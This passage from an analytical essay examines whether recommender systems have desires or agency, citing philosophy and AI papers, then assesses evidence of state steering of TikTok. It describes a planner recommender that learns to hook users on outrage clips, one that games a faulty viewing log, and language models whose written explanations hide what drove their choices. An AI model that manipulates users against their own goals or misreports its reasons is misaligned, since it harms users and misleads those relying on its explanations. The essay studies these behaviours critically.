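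*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such tests, scores purpose in steps. A system that only reacts scores 0. One that can restate its goal but is easily redirected scores 1, one that keeps its goal within a single context scores 2, and one that keeps it despite distractions scores 3. These steps fit systems that take instructions in words better than a recommender, which cannot restate a goal.

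The test measures how much a system behaves like something with intentions, not which outcomes it intends. Averaging also hides differences in foresight, which matter most here. Two recommenders that differed only in foresight, by the full four points, would differ by just 0.8 in the average. They could score 1.0 and 1.8 and both be at level 1. Chiappetta and Mahari say they have not yet validated the test and that human scorers may disagree.

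Their title makes a good point about recommenders, however, because developers decide how much weight a planner gives to later rewards. In the calm and hooked example, a planner shows documentaries if it gives each choice less than about 17% of the weight of the previous one. At 0%, it is the greedy recommender, so it gets the same results on all these tests.

| Test | Does the planner aim to hook users? | Does the greedy recommender? |
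|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if retraining counts as part of the system | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Partly: hooking predicts its choices less well than total viewing time does | No, but it wrongly appears to aim at keeping them calm |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes | No |
| Ashton | Yes, if it can foresee that clips hook users | No |
| Ward and colleagues | Yes, where its choice makes the difference | No |
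| Chiappetta and Mahari | No verdict on particular outcomes | No verdict on particular outcomes |

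## Theories of desire, applied to a recommender

The planning recommender gives up two minutes of viewing to show a calm user an outrage clip, because a hooked user then watches much longer. Most of the formal tests count this as aiming to hook people, but they assume that the planner has something like a desire for viewing time. Whether it has one depends on what a desire is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, enjoys the thought of it, thinks tea would be a good idea and finds her mind returning to it. Some theories treat one of these signs as the essence of desire and the rest as its usual effects, while others consider all the signs together. The choice between theories seldom matters for people, in whom the signs mostly occur together, but it matters more for a recommender, which has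 some of the signs without the others.

### A disposition to bring something about

The most widely held theory of desire builds on Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". In its simplest version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman who stutters is disposed to act in ways that make her stutter but doesn't want to. Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith therefore add belief, so that, roughly, someone who wants an outcome is disposed to do whatever would bring it about if her beliefs were true. A woman who wants a mango may go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. The theory is attractive mainly because it explains how one desire can lead to such different movements.

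In Dennis Stampe's counterexample, a nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought unsettles him so much that he serves that way. He was disposed to do what he believed would produce a double fault, but he did not want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by saying that a desire is a state whose *function* is to bring about its object. The player's belief does not count as a desire because making him serve badly is not its function.

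On the simplest version, the planner wants viewing time and wants users hooked as a means to it. On the versions that require belief, the answer depends on how the planner works. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* distinguishes two ways of controlling behaviour. In goal-directed control, a system represents how valuable each outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to it, then combines the two. In habitual control, it has learned only how good each action is in each situation.

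Psychologists tell these apart in animals by making the reward unappealing. In a 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. The rats later pressed the lever less, although pressing had never been followed by illness. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets.

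A company could do the same to its recommender by announcing that minutes spent on outrage clips no longer count. A planner that stores the table of viewing times recalculates and immediately shows documentaries. A planner that has learned only a number for each action keeps showing clips. Even if one new result completely replaced its old estimate, the value of opening with a clip would fall only from 48 to 40, because the clip now earns nothing but the planner still expects 40 minutes from a hooked user. Opening with a documentary stands at 38, so the planner would show the next calm user the clip again. The first planner has a much better claim to a desire in Smith's sense, because it separates what it values from how it expects to get it, and the second does not.

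### Pleasure, goodness and reasons

The leading alternative holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supported this view by imagining the Weather Watchers, creatures that cannot move but hope for sun and are miserable when it rains. They seem to want sunshine, even though they are not disposed to do anything to get it.

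Real cases suggest that wanting can persist without enjoyment. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes a 1991 study in which heroin users in hospital could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever three thousand times within 45 minutes. They did so for a dose as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls this drive "wanting" and distinguishes it from "liking".

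If desire requires pleasure, the planner almost certainly has no desires. Engineers call the number it receives a reward, but the number's only known role is to adjust the software. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that even in animals, the learning signal and the enjoyment occur at different times. Once an animal has been trained, its dopamine surges at a cue that predicts food, while most of the pleasure comes from eating it.

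Other philosophers connect desire with judgement. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or to escape silence, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn thought this disposition gave him no reason to turn on radios, and many have concluded that it is not a real desire. On this view, someone who really desires a thing sees it as good. T. M. Scanlon says that when someone wants a thing, her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it.

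Animals are the usual difficulty. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is hard to believe that they represent anything as good. A defender could say that things *seem* good to rats in a way that requires no concept of goodness, much as things look far away to creatures with no concept of distance.

The planner resembles Quinn's man in that it turns people towards outrage whenever it can, but represents nothing about why longer viewing would be worth having. Its estimate of 48 minutes only ranks the clip above the documentary. Someone might call this a kind of seeming good, because it makes the clip more attractive, but on Scanlon's view the planner would also have to register the features that count in favour of an option, and a total in minutes doesn't include any.

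### What the reward system treats as a reward

The theory most favourable to the planner comes from Timothy Schroeder, who developed an idea of Fred Dretske's in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later defended it with Nomy Arpaly. Schroeder thinks acting and enjoying are effects of desire, and that a state counts as a desire because of its role in learning. On his view, a creature wants an outcome if its representation of that outcome helps to produce the signal that reinforces whatever led to it.

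His argument resembles the discovery that water is H₂O. People recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists found what explains them. Schroeder holds that people likewise recognise desires by the actions and pleasures that go with them, and that neuroscience has found their common cause in a group of cells in the midbrain that release dopamine. When Parkinson's disease destroys enough of these cells, patients can no longer start voluntary movements, whatever they think it best to do. In a 2001 experiment that Tan cites, researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated the cells. The hearing regions of the rats' brains reorganised to respond better to that tone, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine.

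Computer scientists have a formula that fits much of what dopamine does:

δ = r + V(new state) − V(old state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the estimated total reward from a state onwards, and δ (delta) is the learning signal. A positive δ makes the last action more likely in future. Suppose the planner is still learning. It estimates V at 30 minutes for a calm user with three choices left and 20 minutes for a calm user with two left, but it has learned that V is 40 minutes for a hooked user with two left.

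| First video | Learning signal, δ |
|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 + 20 − 30 = 0 |
| Clip that hooks the user | 8 + 40 − 30 = +18 |
| Clip that does not hook the user | 8 + 20 − 30 = −2 |

The clip gets a strong positive signal only because it hooks the user. On Schroeder's theory, the planner would want viewing time intrinsically and hooked users only as a means to it. An intrinsic desire is for something that would keep producing the signal even if it were no longer associated with other rewards, and hooking the user produces the signal only because viewing is expected to follow. The formal tests give the same result.

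Tan argues that a common type of learning program already meets Schroeder's conditions. Tan's example is a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. One part, the actor, chooses whether to push the cart left or right, and another, the critic, predicts the reward and uses its errors to correct later predictions. To show that the program's numbers represent something, Tan borrows three conditions from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The program must reliably bring about an outcome in varied circumstances, do so because of a process such as learning from feedback, and use correlations between its internal states and the world. A program that has learned to keep the pole up meets all three. Since it also treats some results as rewards, Tan concludes that it can plausibly have desires.

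If this argument works for the pole, it also works for the planner and for software much simpler than either. The video feed adds k × (y − p) to its estimate after each click or non-click. It gets clicks from many different users, does so because of feedback, and uses the correlation between its estimates and people's tastes. A click makes it more likely to show the same kind of video again. By this argument, the feed would want clicks too, even though its learning takes only simple arithmetic.

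A supporter of the reward theory could accept that there are very small desires, but a better response is to insist on Schroeder's requirement that the creature represent the rewarded outcome. A hungry rat tastes the food, and that perception triggers the learning signal. In most recommenders, other software measures the viewing time and sends the recommender a number. The recommender may represent that number without representing that anyone is watching anything. Tan's conditions show that the program has representations, but they don't clearly show that it represents an outcome *as* what it is rewarded for.

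The theory also has odd results for a planner whose developers have stopped training it. Without a learning signal, nothing counts as a reward for the planner any more, so it presumably has no desires, even though it chooses exactly as before. One could attribute the desire to the planner and the training process together, as Kenton and colleagues do with agency, but then the thing that wants viewing time includes much of the company's computer system.

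Critics also object to the theory as an account of human desire. It implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling anything about them or being moved to do anything, which many people find hard to accept. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder conflates two meanings of "reward". Psychologists use the word for whatever reinforces behaviour, with or without awareness, while in ordinary speech a reward is something one works for or deserves. People plausibly want rewards in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't follow that they want whatever reinforces their behaviour. The objection is even stronger for recommenders, because engineers chose the word "reward" for a number in a training procedure.

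Another objection, according to the same review, is that Schroeder's theory implies a hungry child reaching for a bread roll wants it only as a means to keeping her blood sugar and salt at their usual levels. Her appetite may serve that purpose, but she surely wants more than that.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *In Praise of Desire*, Schroeder's later book with Arpaly, raises a problem that concerns hooked users more than recommenders. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so on the reward theory an addict's desire for them can grow without limit. Yet people judge a parent who leaves children in a freezing car to take cocaine a little less harshly than one who leaves them there to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that addicts act partly from habit, so their behaviour makes the desire look stronger than it is. The reviewer is unconvinced,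 because making people aware of a tic often stops it, while awareness does little for an addiction. The reviewer also suspects that some desires come from judgements about what would be best and only pass through the dopamine system on their way to action. If so, Schroeder has described one kind of desire, and a reinforcement learner might have only that kind.

### Does the system pursue its reward?

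In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that reward changes a system during training, but that the system need not represent reward or care about it afterwards. This challenges the common assumption that a system trained on reward ends up seeking it.

This is easiest to see in REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube used. After each choice, the training procedure changes the policy's adjustable numbers by

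α × R × (the direction that makes this choice more likely)

where α sets the size of the step and R is the total reward that followed. If opening with a clip led to 48 minutes and opening with a documentary to 30, the push towards the clip is 1.6 times as strong. R appears in the procedure that adjusts the policy. It need not appear in the policy, which takes in facts about the user and puts out a video. The developers could delete every record of viewing time after training, and the policy would choose as before.

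TurnTrout gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste sets off a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to eating it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward doesn't automatically produce thoughts about reward itself. Similarly, if someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot might understand that it could press the button itself but have no inclination to do so.

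Training selects for systems that get high reward, but that doesn't settle what those systems want, because it selects equally for everything that always goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their main aim.

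*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines when a goal can be written as maximising a total of rewards. It distinguishes the agent's own goals from those of its designer, though the same mathematics can apply to both. So if a company expresses its goal as viewing time, its recommender may or may not have that goal.

The objection is sound, but it applies to some recommenders much more than others. TurnTrout later limited the essay to methods like REINFORCE, in which the system learns a policy directly and has no model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A Q-learning system compares estimates of future reward each time it chooses. The experimental music recommender uses predicted reward even more directly, because it simulates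 several futures and picks the one with the highest total response. TurnTrout expects similar conclusions to hold for systems with a model of the world, but thinks the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation goes into searching when it acts.

Schroeder's other answer is that someone wants the thing whose representation sets off the learning signal, not the signal itself, so the diner wants pizza and not dopamine. But this answer makes a different problem worse. In the video game CoinRun, the coin had set off the agent's learning signal, but the agent steered towards the end of the level. Schroeder's theory implies that the agent wanted the coin, if it wanted anything, while Smith's implies that it wanted to reach the end. Smith's answer is more useful for a recommender because it predicts what the system will do when circumstances change.

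In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), Paul de Font-Reaulx tries to separate the two roles of reward. He argues that in humans, reward signals are *evidence* of value, as signals from the eye are evidence of distance. The pleasure of eating a doughnut suggests that it is worth having, but someone who then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without taking another bite. A button that produced the signal directly would be like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once she knows how it works.

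This is an attractive account of how people can resist a feed that they keep scrolling. It also shows that the planner lacks a way to treat its record of viewing time as misleading, since it uses that record both as its training signal and as its goal. If a fault in the app logged an hour of viewing whenever a phone played a silent video in someone's pocket, the planner would learn to show silent videos. A recommender built on de Font-Reaulx's lines would use viewing time as one imperfect clue to something else, such as what users would endorse.

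### The best interpretation of the whole

On holistic theories, no single sign of desire is essential, and something has a desire if it shows enough of the signs people associate with desire. Functionalists look for an internal state that causes those signs. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett ask what beliefs and desires would make the best sense of the creature's behaviour as a whole. Holistic theories explain why people confidently attribute desires to an unconscious sleeper, a depressed friend who enjoys nothing and a paralysed patient, each of whom lacks some of the signs. Their weakness is that it is unclear what counts as enough. Ned Block's machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, would show nearly all the outward signs.

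Under Dennett's intentional stance, the planner desires viewing time whenever attributing that desire to it predicts its choices better than a description of its design would. For the simple planner with two kinds of video, the attribution improves prediction only slightly, but it helps more as the number of users, videos and routes to longer viewing grows. Davidson argued that nothing can have beliefs unless it understands that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires a language in which to communicate with others. He also thought that desires make sense only alongside beliefs, so his view rules out desires in the planner, but also in dogs and babies, and most people find that too strict.

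### Agency in several dimensions

Dung proposes five dimensions of agency, so one can describe how much of each the planner has instead of asking whether it passes some threshold. Goal-directedness is the basic dimension, and something that lacks it is not an agent. Autonomy is the ability to act without someone else's prompting and to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without another's help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later. Intentionality is acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, endorsing or revising them, would be enough for it.

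The planner does well on goal-directedness and planning but cannot reflect. Its efficacy depends on the app, so adding autoplay can make the same software more of an agent. When users choose from a list, the planner only makes suggestions, which a person has to act on. With autoplay, the video it selects plays unless somebody intervenes.

Barnaby Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses a larger set of dimensions that overlaps with these. It applies eight of its dimensions to a recommender like YouTube's, trained by reinforcement learning to increase watch time.

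| Dimension | Crook's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Training fits every choice to one objective |
| Structural coherence | High | Developers train all the parts together |
| Learning | Fairly high | It handles huge numbers of users and videos, but cannot transfer what it learns to other tasks |
| Flexibility | Moderate to high | It adapts to each user but cannot invent new kinds of action |
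| Autonomy | Low to moderate | It chooses unsupervised, but only when a user opens the app |
| Temporal coherence | Low to moderate | It can plan a sequence but has no lasting memory of its own |
| Reflexivity | Very low | Nothing in it examines its goals |
| Embodiment | Very low | It has no body to move or maintain |

Crook calls the ratings rough, and some are debatable. For example, a feed that sends notifications to bring people back is less passive than one that doesn't. But the uneven profile is plausible, and Crook draws a practical conclusion from it.

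People recognise agents quickly and automatically, by cues such as a body, self-propelled movement and persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling stray dog slows down and perhaps takes another path. How hard an agent is to deal with depends partly on other features, such as how well it learns, adapts and pursues its goals. Animals usually have both the cues and these abilities. A recommender has the abilities but hardly any of the cues, so people deal with it without the caution they would show towards a dog or a salesman.

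Crook argues that this is dangerous when the system is "adversarial", meaning that it behaves as if maximising something that depends on the user acting against her own considered goals. Crook proposes that a system's profile helps to explain a harm if four conditions hold: (1) the user is harmed by acting against her considered goals; (2) the system is adversarial; (3) the harm would have been absent or milder if the system had lacked its abilities as an agent; and (4) the harm would have been absent or milder if the user had recognised the system as an agent. Crook thinks that compulsive use of video and social media plausibly meets all four.

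On the second condition, a recommender that maximises watch time is adversarial only towards some users some of the time, because watch time rises both when people watch too much and when they watch something they are glad to have seen. For the third, Crook relies largely on surveys that link recommenders to excessive viewing, but these can't easily show which causes which.

Crook admits that the fourth condition is the most contentious. The evidence for it is that people respond differently to the same software when researchers call it an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "AI". This shows that labels matter, but not that a user who saw her feed as an agent would close it sooner. Many users already talk about what "the algorithm" wants from them. Crook could reply that such talk expresses a considered opinion, while caution depends on automatic recognition, the kind a growl triggers. An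 experiment could settle this by giving some users a feed with obvious signs of agency and measuring whether they scroll less.

### Recommenders that take instructions and give reasons

Language models could change the profile where it is lowest. In December 2025, Spotify began testing Prompted Playlists in New Zealand. Subscribers describe in their own words what they want to hear, and the software builds a playlist from the description and their listening history, with notes on why it chose the songs. *OneRec-Think* (2025) describes a version of Kuaishou's recommender that writes out its reasoning about a user's past viewing before it picks a video. In a live test, this version raised time spent on the app by 0.159%.

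A request such as "songs from the 1990s that I have never heard" is more explicit than anything the planner had, and it works like the shopping list in Anscombe's example. It describes an outcome that doesn't exist yet, and if a song doesn't match, the software should change the playlist, not the request.

Written reasons are harder to assess. Dung's fifth dimension requires a system to reflect on its reasons. A program that writes "she has watched three films about sailing, so a documentary about the Atlantic would suit her" seems to do something similar, but the sentence may not describe what determined the choice. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models began to favour the first option on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern.

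Even an accurate reason may be incomplete. Suppose someone asks for calming videos, and the system explains that it chose a film of a river because the person wanted something calm. It may have picked that film over thousands of other calm videos because its training favoured whatever keeps people watching. If the person asked Anscombe's "why?" a second time, the system might have no answer, because its training may not have connected its explanations with the company's objective.

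In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide the general question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that the models represent the world. Part of their evidence is a small model that researchers trained only to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of which pieces were where, and when the researchers altered that record, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive. A belief or desire should affect what a system does across many situations, but a model's choices can shift when someone rewords the question.

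"Role Play with Large Language Models" (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a chatbot's statements about its wishes belong to a character that the model is playing. The paper compares them to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If asked to produce that last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one.

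The example is a good reason not to trust a recommender's statements about what it wants. It is weaker evidence against desires that show in conduct. If a system keeps working towards the same outcome through hours of obstacles and changes of wording, it has a stable disposition, whatever character it is playing. A playlist generator can seldom show such persistence, because each request ends in a few seconds. The strongest candidate for having such desires would be an assistant that manages someone's viewing for months, remembers its plans and revises them.

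Such an assistant could meet Smith's conditions and those of most interpretationists, but it might still lack something that desire requires. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, suggests that complex desires about the world must be built from simpler ones, and that systems such as the Go program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, don't "really care" about anything because they lack the simpler ones. An animal wants to reach a river because it is thirsty, and its thirst comes from what keeps it alive, but a recommender's preference for viewing time has no comparable basis.

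### Could it be harmed?

Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare hold that a life goes well to the extent that whoever is living it gets what they want. If a recommender wants people to watch, then a user who closes the app might seem to make the recommender worse off.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini defend a conclusion of this kind in "AI Wellbeing", though for more sophisticated systems. Their main candidates are language agents, programs that store beliefs, plans and goals as sentences and use a language model to act on them. In a 2023 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 25 such agents lived in a simulated town. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and it invited others, who passed on the news and turned up. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents would have desires according to several leading theories of mind, and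 that leading theories of welfare would then imply that things can go well or badly for them. They claim only that there is a significant probability that this is so.

The most common objection is that welfare requires consciousness. Andrew Lee argues that consciousness is what makes an entity a subject of welfare. On this view, if the party's host is not conscious, cancelling the party disappoints nobody. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that consciousness is necessary. Their doubt has some support, because consciousness by itself seems to add too little. If engineers gave an unconscious agent a faint, constant experience unconnected with its goals, it would be strange for the success of its party to start mattering for the agent's sake only then.

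Chris Heathwood offers a way to keep the desire theory while excluding most machines. He distinguishes wanting something in the thin sense of being moved to bring it about from finding it genuinely attractive, and holds that only the second kind of desire affects welfare. Someone who visits a dull relative out of duty wants to go in the thin sense, and is not obviously better off for going. The planner wants viewing time in the thin sense at most. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* similarly suggests that learning from reward may not be what mainly deserves moral concern, since learning is distinct from both liking and wanting.

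Subtracting the same amount from every reward would leave the planner's behavior unchanged, which is another reason to doubt that its rewards measure how well things go for it. Over three choices, hooking the user earns 48 and showing documentaries earns 30. If the developers subtracted 50 from every reward, the totals would be −102 and −120. The planner would still prefer to hook the user, but every reward it received would now be a penalty. Anyone who took the rewards as a measure of its welfare would have to say that the change had made a good existence miserable.

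## TikTok: a recommender that a state might steer

The Internet Research Agency had a plan to influence Americans but no feed of its own, so it depended on how Facebook, Instagram and Twitter ranked its posts. TikTok, a short-video app, worries governments because a state might be able to pressure the company behind its recommender. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, developed the recommender in China, where the law requires the company to assist the government's intelligence work.

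A state's intention could affect a feed in three ways. The state could post, or pay for, videos that do well under the existing ranking. It could secretly have the ranking changed. Or the company could build in filters that its home country's law requires, and these could remain in the software when it is used abroad.

### Romania, 2024: exploiting an unaltered ranking

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent friendly to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. Three weeks earlier, a poll had put him at 1%. Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence* reports that his TikTok campaign probably cost millions of euros, though he declared no spending. On 4 December the president's office released intelligence files that pointed to Russian interference. Two days later the Constitutional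 Court annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the second round.

Observator News' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024?*, describes an alleged scheme in which tens of thousands of fake accounts made Georgescu look popular and TikTok's feed then showed him to other users. A French government report counted 73.2 million views of his hashtag in seven days, about eight for every TikTok user in Romania. The authorities also allege that Bogdan Peșchir, a cryptocurrency trader, spent nearly $1 million on the platform to support the campaign, partly on gifts to people who promoted Georgescu. Peșchir wrote to an acquaintance that he was doing what he could to give Georgescu visibility. He says he simply enjoyed giving presents and also happened to support the candidate.

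Paid comments could promote a video without anyone changing the ranking algorithm. If a feed treats comments as a sign of interest, a thousand paid comments can raise a video's score as much as a thousand sincere ones. Noisemakers drew German torpedoes off course in a similar way, by imitating the sound the torpedoes followed.

Some of the allegations have since gained support. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok reported a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR with mass comments. This shows coordination, but such sellers serve anyone who pays. Romania Insider dates the activity to December 2024, after Georgescu's first-round win, so it may not explain that win. *Администрация TikTok не нашла вмешательства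 РФ в выборы в Румынии*, an article from the Russian regional outlet Piter.tv, cites a US congressional committee report in which TikTok denies finding any network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. Both statements can be true, because accounts can promote a candidate without any link to his staff.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for a set of influencer videos that the intelligence files treated as suspicious. The influencers described a good president without naming one, and many people replied with Georgescu's name. If nobody at the party planned this, any gain for him was a side effect of a rival's advertising.

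The court's ruling did not depend on Russian interference, though people often give that as the reason it annulled the vote. Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence* lists the grounds as opaque funding, unlabelled political advertising and the manipulation of digital platforms. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in 2025, made the same point in a statement that *Руско влияние от поне 10 години* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the court's reasons do not mention Russia and that the annulment did not depend on whether a state was operating the digital tools. The judges could find that the contest had been unfair without deciding whose intention had made it unfair.

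Dan still maintains that the evidence of Russian influence is very strong. On 3 December 2026, he said that a coming official report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He has promised this report at least ten times since taking office. Adevărul complains in *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) that after two years there is still no official account of who intervened, how, and with what effect on the vote. The public evidence that somebody bought attention for Georgescu is therefore good, but the evidence that Russia directed it is weaker, and the evidence that it decided the result is weakest. Septimius Parvu of the Romanian think tank Expert Forum believes that many people were voting against the governing parties, though he can't explain why Georgescu benefited.

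### The American case against TikTok

In the United States, people feared that China would change the ranking itself. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned distributing or updating TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. A sale would count only if it also ended any cooperation with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm.

The government gave two reasons for the law. China could obtain data on 170 million American users, and it could use its power over ByteDance to alter what those users saw in ways no one could detect. In a court filing that Tucker (2024) describes, the Justice Department also alleged that TikTok could gather information in bulk on users' views about gun control, abortion and religion. Such information could help a propagandist choose targets, but being able to collect it is not evidence that anyone used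 it this way.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent, relying only on the concern about data collection. The court concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason anyway, so it did not need to rule on the argument about manipulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of leaving that argument aside, writing that "One man’s 'covert content manipulation' is another’s 'editorial discretion.'" The ruling is therefore not evidence that China had steered the feed. Even on data collection, the justices accepted a prediction about what China might do without finding that it had already done so.

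President Trump put off enforcing the law five times. On 22 January 2026, according to The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version*, ByteDance and a group of investors closed a $14 billion deal for a joint venture to run the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%, while Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX took 15% each. The venture promised to "retrain, test and update" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, but ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. China restricted the export of such algorithms in 2020, which may be why ByteDance did not sell it.

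Other ties remain. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations* reports that some American staff moved to a separate company that ByteDance still owns. Legis1 notes that a firm backed by China's internet regulator has a 1% stake and a board seat in a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences to some of its core technology in China. The board seat could be used to pass on an instruction, but it doesn't prove that this has happened. In a letter to the venture's head, Senator Edward Markey (2026) called the licence exactly the kind of continuing relationship that Congress had tried to prohibit, and asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would keep overseeing it.

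A change of owner doesn't rule out steering either. The law professor Anupam Chander warned that the deal may have replaced feared foreign propaganda with actual domestic propaganda, since the new owners may be close to the president.

### One slanted feed, three possible causes

Suppose a feed has to choose between two videos about Xinjiang, the region where China has imprisoned more than a million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. One video shows the scenery and the other shows the camps. The feed ranks videos by the number of seconds it expects people to watch, and it puts the scenery first. Any of the following could be the reason:

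| Cause | Score of the scenery video | Score of the camps video |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction halves the score of videos about the camps | 12 | 16 × 0.5 = 8 |
| Users would rather watch scenery | 12 | 8 |
| The objective also counts the rest of the visit, and videos about the camps make people leave sooner | 12 + 100 = 112 | 16 + 90 = 106 |

A user sees the same thing in each case, but only the hidden instruction requires anyone to have had a view about China. With the longer objective, the software demotes videos about the camps for the same reason it would demote any other sad video.

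In 2019 the *Guardian* published leaked guidelines that required TikTok's moderators to restrict videos on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and Tibetan independence. TikTok replied that its early rules were meant to reduce conflict and that it had since replaced them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, worry that the licensed algorithm may still contain controls for complying with China's content laws. If so, the state intended those controls to limit what people in China see. Any effect on what Americans see could be a side effect of reusing the software, unless somebody kept the controls for that purpose.

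### What the audits measured

The best-known evidence of a slant comes from the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group based at Rutgers University that studies online manipulation. Its *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) compared how many posts carried a given hashtag on Instagram and on TikTok. For pop culture and general politics, Instagram had about two posts for each one on TikTok, roughly in line with the platforms' numbers of users. For subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, Instagram had more than ten for each one on TikTok. The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to China's interests.

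A hashtag count measures what people posted and the platform left up, not what the feed showed anyone. It also depends on the platforms' ages. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Instagram had existed for years before TikTok. Hong Kong's 2014 protests, for example, would produce a high ratio of Instagram to TikTok posts even if TikTok had never suppressed anything. TikTok was in a poor position to object to the method because it had compared hashtags itself a month earlier to answer claims that it favoured Palestinians, as NBC News' *TikTok’s content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government* notes. In a follow-up report, the Network Contagion Research Institute called its first study preliminary.

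The later work is better designed. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025) compared what TikTok, Instagram and YouTube showed new accounts about Tibet, Tiananmen Square, the Uyghurs and Xinjiang. TikTok showed far less content critical of China than the other two. Using new accounts removes the influence of a user's own history, but not the influence of other users' tastes, which a feed uses to guess what a newcomer will like.

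Finkelstein and colleagues also compared the content TikTok showed with how users responded to it. Users liked and commented on content critical of the Chinese government significantly more than on favourable content, yet TikTok showed a disproportionate amount of favourable content. A ranking based on likes and comments should have promoted the critical content instead, so this is the most suggestive evidence for a hidden instruction. But TikTok may give more weight to viewing time. People could easily watch a video of mountains to the end without commenting, and leave an angry comment on a video about a camp after five seconds.

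What the feed shows also depends on which videos are posted. KQED reports that the institute itself attributed much of the favourable content to state-linked sources, including news outlets and travel influencers who post harmless films from Xinjiang. That would be evidence of a state posting into the feed, as in Romania, which can be done without changing the ranking. TikTok strongly denied the institute's claims.

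Finally, the researchers surveyed 1,214 Americans and found that heavy TikTok users viewed China's human rights record more favorably. TikTok may have changed their minds, but people who already liked China may also have been more comfortable using a Chinese app. The audits are reasonable evidence that TikTok offered less criticism of China than its rivals did, but much weaker evidence about why.

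### Evidence that would separate the causes

The company could test directly whether users' tastes explain the ranking by showing both Xinjiang videos to randomly chosen users and measuring how long they watch each one. If people watched the video of the camps for 16 seconds and the video of the scenery for 12, a simple preference for scenery couldn't explain the ranking.

Outsiders could do something similar with pairs of new accounts. They would use one account to linger on every video that criticises China, and the other to linger on every video that criticises some other government, so that both showed an equally strong taste for criticism. If people had posted as many good videos of each kind, but only the second account's feed filled with criticism, something other than the user's taste would be keeping it out of the first account's feed.

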